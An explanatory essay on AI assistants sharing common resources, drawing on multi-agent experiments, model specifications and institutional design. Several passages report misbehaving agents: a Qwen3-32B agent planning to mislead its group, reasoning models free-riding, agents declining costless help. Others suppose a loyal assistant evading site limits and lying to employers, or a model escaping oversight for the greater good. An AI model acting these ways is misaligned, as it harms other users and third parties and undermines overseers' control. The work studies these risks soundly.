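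Assistants mostly don't work like that at present. Each copy deals with one user's request and can't see what other copies are doing for other people. If ten herders asked ten copies how to earn the most, each would be advised to keep 10 animals, and they would all end up where they started. The copies could find the better outcome without communicating if each took into account that the other nine would give the same answer. Each would then recommend 5.5 animals, which is good advice only for a herder whose neighbours are asking the same model.

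### When heavier use does no lasting harm

A rise in demand alone doesn't show that a resource is in trouble, because capacity can rise too. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before. But the committee that oversees reviewing tripled to 28,000 people, according to *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026), which left about a third fewer papers for each member. People who write papers can usually review them too, so new authors can add to a conference's reviewing capacity, whereas new herders only use up a common pasture. The added reviews may be of lower quality, though, since much of the work falls on unpaid researchers early in their careers.

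AI can help people review papers faster as well as write them faster. The organisers of another conference, which handled over 24,000 papers, randomly assigned some reviewers to either a rule that banned language models or one that allowed limited help from them. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that the choice of rule had almost no effect on scores or on which papers were accepted. However, in a later survey, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted using a language model anyway, so the two groups differed less than the organisers intended.

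There is also no externality if users pay for what they take. A company that charges for each request can spend the money on more servers and profit from the extra requests that assistants make. Free services like arXiv and git.kernel.org are vulnerable because they have no such income. Even so, overuse can damage them without ruining them. Ryabitsev says git.kernel.org is usually still fast, although its managers are switching off features to keep it that way.

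A loss to competitors can also be a gain to somebody else. Galdin and Silbert estimate that when cover letters become useless, workers lose 4% of the benefit they get from the market, partly because they have to compete on price. Employers gain less than 1%, because the savings from lower wages slightly outweigh the harm from hiring less able people. The market as a whole loses about 1%, so counting only the workers' losses would greatly overstate the overall harm.

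In other markets, competition benefits customers more than it hurts sellers. Suppose the ten herders are companies, and an animal's worth is the price customers pay. When the companies compete, they sell 100 units at a price of 10. If one AI model sets output for all ten, the same coordination that would prevent overgrazing creates a cartel. The companies then sell 55 units at a price of 55 and earn 2,025 more in total, but customers lose 3,487.5.

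Courts have already faced a similar case. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, and accused it of helping them avoid competition by pooling their private data. In November 2025 RealPage agreed to restrict its use of such data, without admitting wrongdoing. Tenants would have no reason to welcome software that taught landlords to benefit one another by competing less.

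## What AI agents do when they share a resource

The herder model assumes that each assistant does the best it can for its own user. Real language models may be more generous, since they learn from human writing, or they may be too short-sighted to serve even their own user well. Researchers have tested the assumption by giving groups of AI agents a shared resource and few or no rules for using it.

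### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known of these tests, a simulation called GovSim. Five agents running on the same language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but fishing ends for good if fewer than five tons remain. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the lake refills completely each time, and they can keep fishing for all 12 months of the game. Two other versions use the same arithmetic but describe sheep on a pasture and factories on a river.

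The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, kept the resource from running out for the full year in 8 of 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7, GPT-4 Turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. The other eight models in the main results never did, and they usually emptied the resource in the first month.

Greed is a poor explanation for this. Agents that emptied the lake at once got about 20 tons each, while a year of restraint would have given them 120 each. Even when the other four agents take only 10 tons each, an agent gets more by taking 10 tons a month, for a total of 120, than by grabbing the remaining 60 at once. Grabbing makes sense only for an agent that expects the others to grab too, so the early months are more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma.

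The models mostly seem to have failed to think ahead. When the researchers asked how much to catch without any discussion, the models chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Models that better predicted what the others would take made the resource last longer. Talking also helped, as the better models overused the resource by 22% more without it.

The researchers also tried telling each agent that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount, a hint based on the moral question "What if everybody does that?" Groups given the hint lasted four months longer on average. But the hint also gave the agents the safe limit, which they might otherwise have miscalculated, so the improvement may have had little to do with morality. *Theory of Scene* (2026) leaves the hint out of its own version of GovSim for a similar reason.

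*Kant-Q* (2026) tests the idea without a hint, using simple programs that learn which catch works best when every agent makes the same choice. In the GovSim fishery, the programs settled on 10 tons each and never overfished. The rule benefits each agent only if the others follow it too.

A single selfish agent can do a lot of damage. Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer to groups of four GPT-4o agents and told it to care only about its own profit. The share of groups that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%, and the average catch per agent fell by nearly half. In one run, the others talked the newcomer into taking less.

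In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) report a worse result. They trained a newer model, Qwen3-32B, on invented documents that described AI users as exploitative. In a similar simulation, one agent with this training ruined all 15 groups it joined, although the other four agents could sustain the resource. In the first month of every run, it privately planned to mislead them. An agent trained on documents about helpful users left 14 of 15 groups intact. Discussion therefore gives a group little protection when nobody can punish lying.

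### Do more capable models cooperate less?

Stronger models did better in GovSim. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that GPT-5, a later model, sustained a similar resource in all five runs while harvesting as much as it safely could. But GPT-4o and the much smaller GPT-4o mini also succeeded in every run, so this game was probably easier than GovSim, and we can't use its results to measure how much models have improved.

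*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) found that reasoning makes models more selfish. The study used a public goods game like Fehr and Gächter's, but without punishment. The game doubled contributions and split them equally among four players, so each player got back only half of their own contribution. GPT-4o gave its points away in 96 of 100 games, but in only 33% of games when it had to reason through 15 steps first.

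They also compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Each model played 100 one-off games.

| Models compared | Gave without reasoning | Gave with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 | 96 | 20 |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek's V3 and R1 | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 99 | 93 |

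Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 agents. In mixed groups, o1 agents earned more than GPT-4o agents by free-riding on them, but groups with more o1 agents earned less.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a longer game. Seven agents received 20 tokens in each of 15 rounds, and could join either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or one whose members could not. Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people had in an earlier experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed an average of 5.4.

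However, the reasoning model o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned for longer. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the lowest reasoning setting to 12.6 at the highest, though the second figure comes from a single run. Even so, the agents earned about 37 tokens a round at the highest setting, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. They also used more punishment relative to rewards, which probably explains the loss.

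These results can be reconciled with those from GovSim. An agent that thinks ahead will see that it does better by leaving fish in the lake in GovSim, but by keeping its points in a one-off public goods game. A model that became better at finding its own advantage would therefore look more cooperative in GovSim and less cooperative in the public goods game.

Reasoning doesn't always lead to free-riding, though, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behavior barely changed with reasoning. Reasoning also no longer seems necessary for free-riding, because *CoopEval* (2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-off dilemmas whether or not they use reasoning.

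Self-interest doesn't explain every failure to cooperate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes agents that could help one another without losing anything themselves. Some still didn't, even when instructed to cooperate, and more capable models sometimes helped less. In their private reasoning, the agents often treated the task as a competition. A tiny reward for helping changed the behaviour of models that understood the task but would not cooperate.

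### What happens in larger groups

Far more than seven assistants may use the same website. To study larger groups, Willis and colleagues had models write complete strategies in advance, which a computer could then play against one another using little computing power. Three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, described each strategy in words and then turned it into code. Half of the instructions asked for a selfish strategy, using words such as "opportunistic", and half for a collective one, using words such as "altruistic". Each model wrote 512 strategies for each attitude in each of three games, for 9,216 in total.

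Every game lasted 20 rounds, and players could see only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. In the public goods game, contributions were doubled and split equally among all players. In the threshold game, everyone received 2 if at least half the group paid 1. In the commons game, each player took either a full share of the stock or half a share. The stock grew back if everyone took half a share and ran out if everyone took a full one.

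The researchers first mixed selfish and collective strategies from the same model in groups of up to 256. Large, mostly selfish groups usually did badly, but the models differed. In the public goods game, GPT's selfish strategies came close to the worst possible result, while Gemini's cooperated often enough to do well. In the commons game, Gemini did well in groups of four, whatever the mixture, but in groups of 64 it scored only halfway between the worst and best possible results, even when every strategy was collective.

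This may be because Gemini's collective strategies needed a lot of cooperation from others. In a public goods game with four players, they most resembled a rule of cooperating only if all three others had just cooperated. In a large group, somebody nearly always defects. So asking an assistant to act for the common good may not be enough if its strategy doesn't suit the size of the group.

The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with one of the three models and either a selfish or a collective instruction. After each set of games, every user compared results with another user chosen at random, and was more likely to copy that user's model and instruction if they had earned more. This continued for 2,000 generations. In the table, 0% is the lowest total a group could earn and 100% is the highest.

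| Game | Result in groups of 4 | Result in groups of 64 | Collective users in groups of 4 | Collective users in groups of 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Threshold | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Commons | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The 23% for the threshold game is slightly below the 24% that a group of 64 scores when nobody contributes. That score is not the lowest possible, because the worst outcome is to fall one contribution short and waste all the others. In the commons game, groups of four harvested about 9.6 times the original stock over the 20 rounds, while groups of 64 harvested about 2.4 times.

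Group size matters partly because it changes how much of a contribution the player gets back. In the public goods game, a contribution of 1 returns 0.5 to the giver in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. A player in a group of four also has more influence on the others, since each of them sees only three other players' choices.

Willis and colleagues suggest another reason. If half of all users are collective, about one in 16 randomly formed groups of four will have only collective members. Those members earn a lot, so others copy them. A group of 64 will almost never have only collective members, so they nearly always share their gains with selfish members, who earn more. This is close to Hardin's argument that conscience eliminates itself, and it likewise depends on people copying whoever earns the most.

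The good result for small groups in the commons game also depended heavily on one model, Gemini. By the end, 84% of users had chosen it, and nearly half of them had given it selfish instructions. In small groups, its selfish strategies were mild enough to leave the stock in good condition.

The simulation leaves out much of what might prevent a collapse. The agents cannot talk or recognise one another, and nobody can charge for the resource or block heavy users. The users have no loyalty to a product and care only about their earnings. The simulation also shows where the population ends up, but not how quickly it gets there. If users compared their results once a week, 2,000 generations would take 38 years. The result supports the general claim that large groups are at greater risk more strongly than it supports a prediction that any particular service will fail.

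### Shared energy and scarce capacity

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of a model a shared reserve of electricity. Each agent had a surplus by day and needed more at night. It could store energy for itself, give some to the reserve, draw from the reserve or cut its own use. The researchers told each agent to keep its own electricity service going, and it couldn't talk to the others or see what they took. Like a fish population, the reserve grew fastest at a medium level and more slowly when it was nearly empty.

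The researchers tested GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Grok 4.3. All three preserved the reserve when demand was no higher than its maximum refill rate, but drained it when demand was 10% or 20% above that rate. At 20%, early requests averaged 1.21 times the maximum refill rate, so the agents apparently asked for everything they needed. Their own electricity service was then worse in later rounds.

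This goes beyond the usual tragedy of the commons, because selfish agents that planned ahead would have done better. The researchers calculated that the reserve would have survived if each agent had cared only about its own service but valued the next round at 95% of the present one. The actual agents behaved as if they cared much less about the future, even though they were instructed to keep the service going. GovSim's agents made much the same mistake in 2024, so newer models may still make it, though small versions of these models may plan less well than the best ones.

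Some resources, such as a charging station, have a fixed capacity but don't run down. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studies seven devices that repeatedly decide whether to try to use such a resource. A device gains a point if it tries when there is room or holds back when there isn't, and otherwise loses one. The devices don't know the capacity or how many others there are. Johnson compared a simple population with more sophisticated ones that used different AI models, learned from experience or formed groups.

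The most sophisticated populations almost never overloaded the resource when it had room for more than about half of the devices, but with less room they overloaded it more often than the simplest population did. When there was room for only one device, a population that could learn and form groups overloaded the resource 91.5% of the time, although some of its members did very well.

The experiment doesn't fully support the title of Johnson's paper. The devices ran on models from the era of GPT-2, which are thousands of times smaller than today's best. The simplest population also had an important advantage, and part of the difference comes from this information that the other populations didn't have. Each of its devices flipped a coin weighted to match the capacity. With one place and seven devices, each would try to use the resource one time in seven, and together they would overload it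 only 26% of the time. Johnson also cites a separate study in which larger commercial models did worse than small ones at the same game.

### When people choose an agent to act for them

In most of these experiments, the researchers set the agents' goals. People who choose their own agent may care about more than money. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, using the shared-disaster game with which Milinski and colleagues had studied climate change. In their version, a group that missed its target had a 90% risk of losing whatever its members had left.

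When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups reached the target. When they chose one of five simple agents to play for them, 13 of 15 did. The agents followed fixed rules, such as giving the maximum every round or giving only if others had given enough. In eight more groups, people programmed their own agents, and seven of those groups reached the target. There were so few groups that the improvement could be due to chance, but few people chose an agent that gave nothing.

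The researchers suggest that delegation helps people commit to a plan. Someone who plays in person may stop giving after seeing another player give nothing, but someone who has already chosen an agent can't react on impulse. Groups that mixed three people with three agents did about as well as all-human groups. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes other research in which a few simple bots did improve cooperation or coordination, so the effect probably depends on the situation.

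*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos et al., 2025) reports a later, larger experiment with 460 people in groups of four. It lowered the risk of loss to 50%, a level at which players can expect to do just as well if nobody gives anything. This time, delegation made success less likely. In the first game, 42 of 71 groups with programmed agents reached the target, compared with 37 of 44 groups that played for themselves.

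The problem was imprecision more than selfishness. People who delegated gave something in more rounds, but they couldn't adjust their agent during the game, so some groups gave too much and others fell just short. People playing for themselves could make up a small shortfall near the end. They did this especially well when they could give any whole number from 0 to 4 each round, and 91% of those groups succeeded.

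Both experiments found that delegation made earnings more unequal. When people can't change their agents, a generous agent may keep making up for a selfish one until the game ends. Despite this, people who delegated and failed gave more in a second game, while groups that had played for themselves and failed tended to give less. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that people may see a selfish agent as a mistake rather than a betrayal, or may decide more calmly in advance.

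Most people in the 2022 experiment said they would rather play for themselves next time, though more of those who had programmed their own agent were willing to delegate again. People also tended to underestimate how much agents contributed. In mixed groups that failed, 80% of the human players thought that people had contributed more, although the agents had contributed very slightly more.

People may still delegate to AI when it is convenient, even though participants in one experiment were reluctant to. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), participants handed at least a fifth of their decisions to an AI in every situation, and more than half when they had to decide whether to trust another player. Delegating also meant they didn't have to write a justification.

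The delegation experiments with fixed rules may be a poor guide to language-model assistants. Such an assistant could correct a small shortfall during the game, which would improve precision. But if it can change its plan whenever another agent does less than expected, the user loses the benefit of committing to a plan.

### How well small games predict real behaviour

The way researchers describe a game can affect how models play as much as its incentives do. Models did better in GovSim when the scenario involved fish than when it involved sheep or factories, although the arithmetic was the same. Models may also have learned from their training data how such experiments usually turn out. Li and Shirado tried to reduce this problem by not telling their agents in advance that they would play for several rounds.

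Memory can also change how much agents cooperate. In one of the games in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it could see one past round but only 25% when it could see 80. Another model, Gemma-3-12B, cooperated almost every time, however many rounds it could see. A short test could therefore be misleading about how an assistant with months of records will behave.

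*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) found that standard tests of how much a model values its own payoff, other people's payoffs or the environment did not reliably predict what it did in a social dilemma. Its choices in other dilemmas predicted its behaviour better. This suggests that these games measure something lasting about a model, though all the dilemmas in the study were simple and had clearly stated payoffs.

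AI assistants in everyday use rarely get a clear description of the resource they share. An agent in GovSim is told how many fish are left and how fast they breed, but an assistant searching for a camera usually can't see how busy a website's servers are or how many other assistants are using them. An assistant that never overfishes in GovSim could still overload the site. To test this, researchers could give many assistants ordinary errands on a website that slows down under heavy use, without mentioning a shared resource, and count how many pages they request.

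## The case for AI that serves its user within outside limits

If agents empty a shared lake, defenders of loyal AI would rather change the rules for using the lake than make the agents more concerned for one another. In their view, an assistant should do its best for the person it works for, while laws, taxes and published rules protect everyone else. A defence lawyer already works this way, arguing one side as well as possible in a court that has rules and a judge.

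### What a duty of loyalty requires

People who hire a broker or a lawyer can't give instructions for every situation, because they can't foresee them all. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, explain that the law deals with this through a duty of loyalty, which requires everything agents do in that role to benefit the client. Suppose a client sends an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000, and the agent finds them for $9,000. The agent can't keep the other $1,000, even if the client never thought to forbid it.

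An agent's duty of loyalty has limits. A client can consent to a conflict of interest they know about. A client can't authorize an agent to break the law, so loyalty is no defense to fraud. Lawyers may not lie to a court to win a case, and in most American states they may reveal a client's secret to prevent a death. The law also protects the people an agent deals with, who may need to know whom the agent represents. But no general exception lets an agent give away a client's money because a stranger needs it more.

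In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) want AI assistants to follow a similar principle. They worry mainly that an assistant will secretly favour the company that built it. They don't think disclosure is enough, because companies would either put the notices in terms that nobody reads or show so many that people click them away. They argue that an assistant could be more loyal than any lawyer, since it has no salary or pride to protect. They would let it do anything legal that serves the user, and would even allow minor exceptions to the legal limit. If a user on the way to hospital asks a self-driving car to go slightly over the speed limit, the car could point out that this is illegal and let the user take responsibility.

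The AI researcher Stuart Russell points out that an assistant can obey the law and still behave terribly. In his example, a user has accidentally agreed to have dinner with both his wife and a visiting secretary-general on the same evening, so the assistant delays the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues reply that a loyal assistant would reflect its user's manners, and few users would want the plane delayed. They also suggest a setting for how much the assistant weighs other people's interests, with a required minimum. That minimum is a concession, because it makes every assistant give some weight to other people's interests, whether or not its user wants it to.

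### Why users need to know whose side an assistant is on

Suppose a user wants something for less than $500, and an assistant finds it at $450 and at $425. Riedl and Desai describe an assistant that chooses the $450 offer because its developer has a deal with the seller. Another assistant might choose the same offer because that seller pollutes less. The user never hears about the cheaper offer in either case, so they can't tell the two apart. If assistants may trade their users' interests for good causes, a developer can pass off a commercial deal as a good cause. A rule that the assistant must report the cheapest offer is much easier to check.

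People also tell more to an adviser they trust, so the adviser can help them better. Patients, for example, tell more to a doctor who isn't trying to save money for others.

A model that judges what is good for people may also replace their opinions with its own. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, invented profiles of 100 American voters and asked four models to predict how each would vote on various policies. They then had the models estimate how each policy would affect the voter over time, and recorded the vote with the better estimated outcome. On contested issues, GPT-4o's votes matched its own default answer 63% of the time when it predicted the voters' choices, and 83% when it gave most weight to their long-term interests. Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

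On issues where experts largely agree, such as vaccination, the same change moved votes towards the experts' view. The voters were fictional, and the models were judging each voter's own interests rather than the public's, so this is only indirect evidence about commons problems. But it suggests that models judge more reliably whether an antibiotic helps a cold than how people should share a scarce resource.

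Loyal AI might also be easier to control. A comment on the LessWrong post *Claude's new constitution* discusses the argument that a model with long-term goals could decide to escape human oversight for the greater good, while a model that only follows its current instructions would not have that reason to escape. The commenter doubts that this difference will last, because people will give long-term goals to obedient models too.

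### Who decides what the common good is

An assistant that serves the common good needs some idea of what that is, and for now a private company would supply it. When Anthropic published *Claude’s Constitution*, a set of principles for its Claude models, in 2023, it admitted that the selection "reflects our own choices as designers". *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (Sibarium, 2026) profiles the ethicists who now help to shape Claude's values, who are unelected and unknown to most of the people their decisions affect.

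Later in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The organisers identified two groups whose members tended to vote alike, and looked for rules that both groups supported. One proposal was that AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another was that it should put individual liberty and personal responsibility above collective welfare. The groups disagreed about both, so the organisers adopted neither.

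This supports the claim that a company has no mandate to put the common good first, but it doesn't justify strict loyalty either. The participants were also judging very general statements, and people who disagree about liberty and the common good might still agree that nobody should send a small library's website a million requests a day. Voters settle many such practical questions without agreeing on a philosophy, which is a good reason to let laws and published rules set the limits.

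### How Anthropic and OpenAI draw the line

Neither company aims for strict loyalty. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but "won't violate safety codes that protect others". In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side but not represent its interests.

Anthropic lists seven things that Claude must never do, such as helping someone make biological weapons. Overusing a shared resource isn't one of them, so Claude has to use its judgement, considering how likely and severe the harm is and how many people it affects. Anthropic also asks for care with requests that are legal but moderately harmful to others. The comparison with a contractor doesn't cover this, because a contractor can usually stop worrying once the building meets the code. If Claude decides not to help with part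 of a task, it should tell the user instead of secretly doing the work badly, so that they can look for help elsewhere.

Many people send Claude similar messages, so Anthropic describes Claude's answers as "more like policies than individual choices" and suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 users sending the same message. If they ask which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas, most are probably curious or want to stay safe, so Claude should tell them. Other requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one user in a million would misuse the answer.

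The exercise is mainly for handling a few users with bad intentions. In a commons, all 1,000 users can have good intentions and still do harm together, but the exercise can help there too. In the herder model, it would lead each copy of Claude to recommend the smaller herd that is best for the group, though this still works only if the neighbours use Claude too.

Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks to so many people that it could make their opinions more alike. They warn that mistakes can repeat across conversations, and conclude that Claude should usually behave as people expect. If it has doubts about a task, it should raise them or decline rather than take drastic action on its own. The similarity between copies is therefore also an argument for loyalty to the user, because acting on a mistaken idea of the common good would affect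 every user at once.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Same Dice* (2026) gives a small example of how alike the copies can be. Forty copies of one Claude model each picked a number from 1 to 100, and all picked 37. When the experimenters asked another forty for a number that few others would choose, 18 picked 60 because they had all used the same identifier from their surroundings as a source of randomness. Copies with a private source of randomness spread out about as well as dice would. A loyal assistant could use private randomness to avoid sending all its users to the same quiet beach, since each would prefer an empty one.

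On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation. Users direct the model within boundaries that OpenAI and app developers set, but the model should also consider the foreseeable consequences of its actions and the people affected, and follow relevant social norms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

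OpenAI has also made a promise that resembles the traditional duty of loyalty. It says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good.

OpenAI puts more emphasis on the user's intentions, while Anthropic puts more on the model's own judgement. The difference may not matter much for a commons, because a single copy of a model that loads a few hundred web pages often can't foresee that the site will slow down.

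### A request to send 500 job applications

Suppose a user asks an assistant to apply for 500 jobs. To see how this affects other people, imagine 1,000 job seekers and 1,000 vacancies. Each employer interviews five applicants chosen at random, so there are always 5,000 interviews. The table shows how many interviews one job seeker can expect.

| | Everyone else sends 50 applications | Everyone else sends 500 |
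| --- | --- | --- |
| This person sends 50 | 5 | 0.5 |
| This person sends 500 | 49 | 5 |

A job seeker who sends 500 applications gets about ten times as many interviews as they would by sending 50, whatever the others do. But if everyone sends 500, each person gets five interviews, the same as if everyone had sent 50. Each employer then has 500 applications to read. At two minutes each, this takes nearly 17 hours instead of less than two hours.

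A strictly loyal assistant would first check whether sending 500 applications helps its user. Real employers don't choose at random, and one careful application for a suitable job may be worth more than ten careless ones. But AI makes careful applications easy to write, so sending all 500 will often be best for the user. If a job site allows only 50 per person, a strictly loyal assistant will look for a legal way around the limit. It may also tell each of the 500 employers that it is the user's first choice.

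An assistant that is loyal within limits would also send 500 applications if no rule forbids it, but it would respect the site's limit and wouldn't tell every employer the same flattering lie. It could suggest a shorter list and explain why, then leave the decision to the user. It wouldn't secretly send only 50, or write 450 bad letters to spare the employers.

An assistant that limited its user to 50 applications while everyone else sent 500 would cut that person's interviews from 5 to 0.5. Employers would hardly notice, because the average number of applications per vacancy would fall from 500 to 499.55. A limit of 50 for everybody would leave each person with five interviews and save each employer 15 hours. Users of loyal assistants therefore have no reason to hold back alone, but they lose nothing by supporting a limit for everyone, which would save them a lot of pointless work.

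A real limit would hurt people who need to send more applications, for instance because many employers discriminate against them. A small fee for each application would be more flexible, but it would be hardest on people who have been out of work for a long time.

### Harms that are legal, small and noticed late

Outside limits protect a commons only if somebody sets them in time. Many harms to a commons are legal and individually tiny, and people notice them only once they have grown. The limit on arXiv submissions, for example, came only after submissions had nearly doubled. Building codes like the ones in Anthropic's comparison have often followed a deadly fire or collapse.

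An assistant that weighs each request separately will miss such harms too. The 450 extra applications take up 15 hours of strangers' time, which may seem reasonable if it helps someone find work. If 10 million people make the same request, their applications take up 150 million hours, and the applicants as a group get no more interviews than before. If Mancur Olson was right about large groups, the people who lose these hours won't organise, so the law will be slow to respond.

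A defender of loyalty can reply that limits don't have to come from a legislature. Whoever manages a resource can often set one quickly, as arXiv did. Enforcing it is harder, as the managers of git.kernel.org found. Developers could help by making assistants identify themselves and obey posted limits, even when a user would gain by evading them. This fits the legal principle that people who deal with an agent should be able to find out whom the agent represents. Such behavior is also easy to check, and it doesn't require an assistant to decide what the common good is.

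Developers are also better placed than a single copy of a model to notice a growing problem, because they can see patterns across many conversations. In *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak points out that copies of a model don't share memories and often work on a small task without knowing what it is for. He concludes that a model has much less context than an employee, and that its behaviour isn't necessarily the main way to make AI safe. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also acknowledged that model behaviour alone can't remove every risk. If a developer found that its assistants were overloading small websites, it could publish a default limit on page requests.

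An assistant can follow such a default without being very disloyal to its user. Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own initiative than for what a user requests. Someone who asks an assistant to find a good camera hasn't asked for 1,000 page requests, and may not mind if it stops at 50. The 500 job applications are different, because the user asked for exactly that number.

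Loyal assistants could also help their users get better rules. Aguirre and colleagues point out that spam filters work well because they pool people's spam reports, and suggest that assistants could similarly help people with a common interest coordinate. An assistant could tell a job seeker that a limit for everyone would save a lot of work, and offer to write to the job site in favour of one. Olson's trade unionists wanted compulsory dues for much the same reason.

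These replies are fairly convincing where somebody manages the resource, as with a website or a fishery, but weaker where nobody does. Cover letters lose their value to employers as AI makes them all look good, but nobody can limit how many good letters people write. Nobody manages the variety of topics that scientists study, either. In such cases, the only limit may be a default that a developer chooses, which again leaves a private company to decide what the common good requires. If the developer publishes the default, users can at least see it and object, but they can also switch to a rival assistant without the limit.

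## The case for building institutions among AI agents

A developer that makes its assistants take less from a shared resource can lose customers to a rival that doesn't. A rule that binds every agent using the resource avoids this problem, because users gain nothing by switching. Some researchers therefore want to design the rules between agents instead of relying on each agent to behave well. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) argues that "a collective of safe agents is not a safe collective by default". *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* (Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues) makes the same argument about agents that share databases or computing power. In the herder model, for example, ten honest, law-abiding assistants that each advise their own herder to keep 10 animals will still ruin the pasture.

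### How four tools change the payoffs

In *CoopEval*, Emanuel Tewolde and colleagues compare four ways to make cooperation rewarding. Their version of the prisoner's dilemma, which illustrates each one, starts both agents with 1 point. An agent that cooperates gives up its point so that its partner gets 2.

| What the agent does | Payoff if its partner cooperates | Payoff if its partner defects |
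| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Defects | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperates under a contract | 2 | 2 |
| Defects under a contract | 1 | 1 |

Under the contract, an agent that defects gives its partner 2 points. Without the contract, defecting earns an agent 1 point more than cooperating, whatever its partner does. The penalty reverses this, so cooperating earns 1 point more. Any penalty above 1 point would be enough to make cooperating the better choice.

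A mediator acts for the agents that accept it, following a plan that everyone can read in advance. Suppose it cooperates for both agents if both accept, but defects for an agent whose partner refuses. If the partner accepts, an agent gets 2 by accepting and at most 1 by refusing. If the partner refuses, an agent that accepts gets the same as it would by defecting. Accepting is therefore never worse than refusing.

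Repeated play can encourage cooperation because an agent that defects now may earn less in later rounds. If each round has an 80% chance of leading to another, two agents will play five rounds on average and can expect to earn 10 points each if they always cooperate. An agent that defects in the first round gets 3 points for that round. If its partner never cooperates again, it can expect only 4 more, for a total of 7.

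In a reputation system, agents change partners every round but can see how each new partner has behaved. The arithmetic is the same as long as new partners punish agents with bad records. But an agent that punishes a cheat by defecting gets a defection on its own record, so later partners also need to know whom it was punishing.

Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four tools can support any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. For tools that depend on continued play, the chance of play continuing must be high enough. But universal defection also remains an equilibrium. For example, everybody may refuse whatever contract is offered. The tools therefore make a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt, where cooperation still depends on agents expecting it from one another.

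### How well the tools worked

CoopEval also used three other dilemmas. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, the player who named the lower price receives that price plus $2, and the other receives it minus $2. Each player gains by undercutting the other, until both name $2. In the trust game, one player can invest money with another, who can share the proceeds or keep everything. In the public goods game, each of three players gets back only half of what they contribute.

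The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, which played both with and without reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and matched it with all the others, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. Without any of the tools, the newer models nearly always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, though much less in the public goods game.

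In the table, 0% is what players earn if everyone defects, and 100% is what they earn if everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which the models that earned more became more common.

| Tool | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 23% | not tested |
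| Reputation, own record only | 32% | not tested |
| Repeated play | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Copying whoever earned the most destroyed cooperation in the large groups that Willis and colleagues simulated. Here it promoted cooperation, because the tools made cooperating the more profitable choice.

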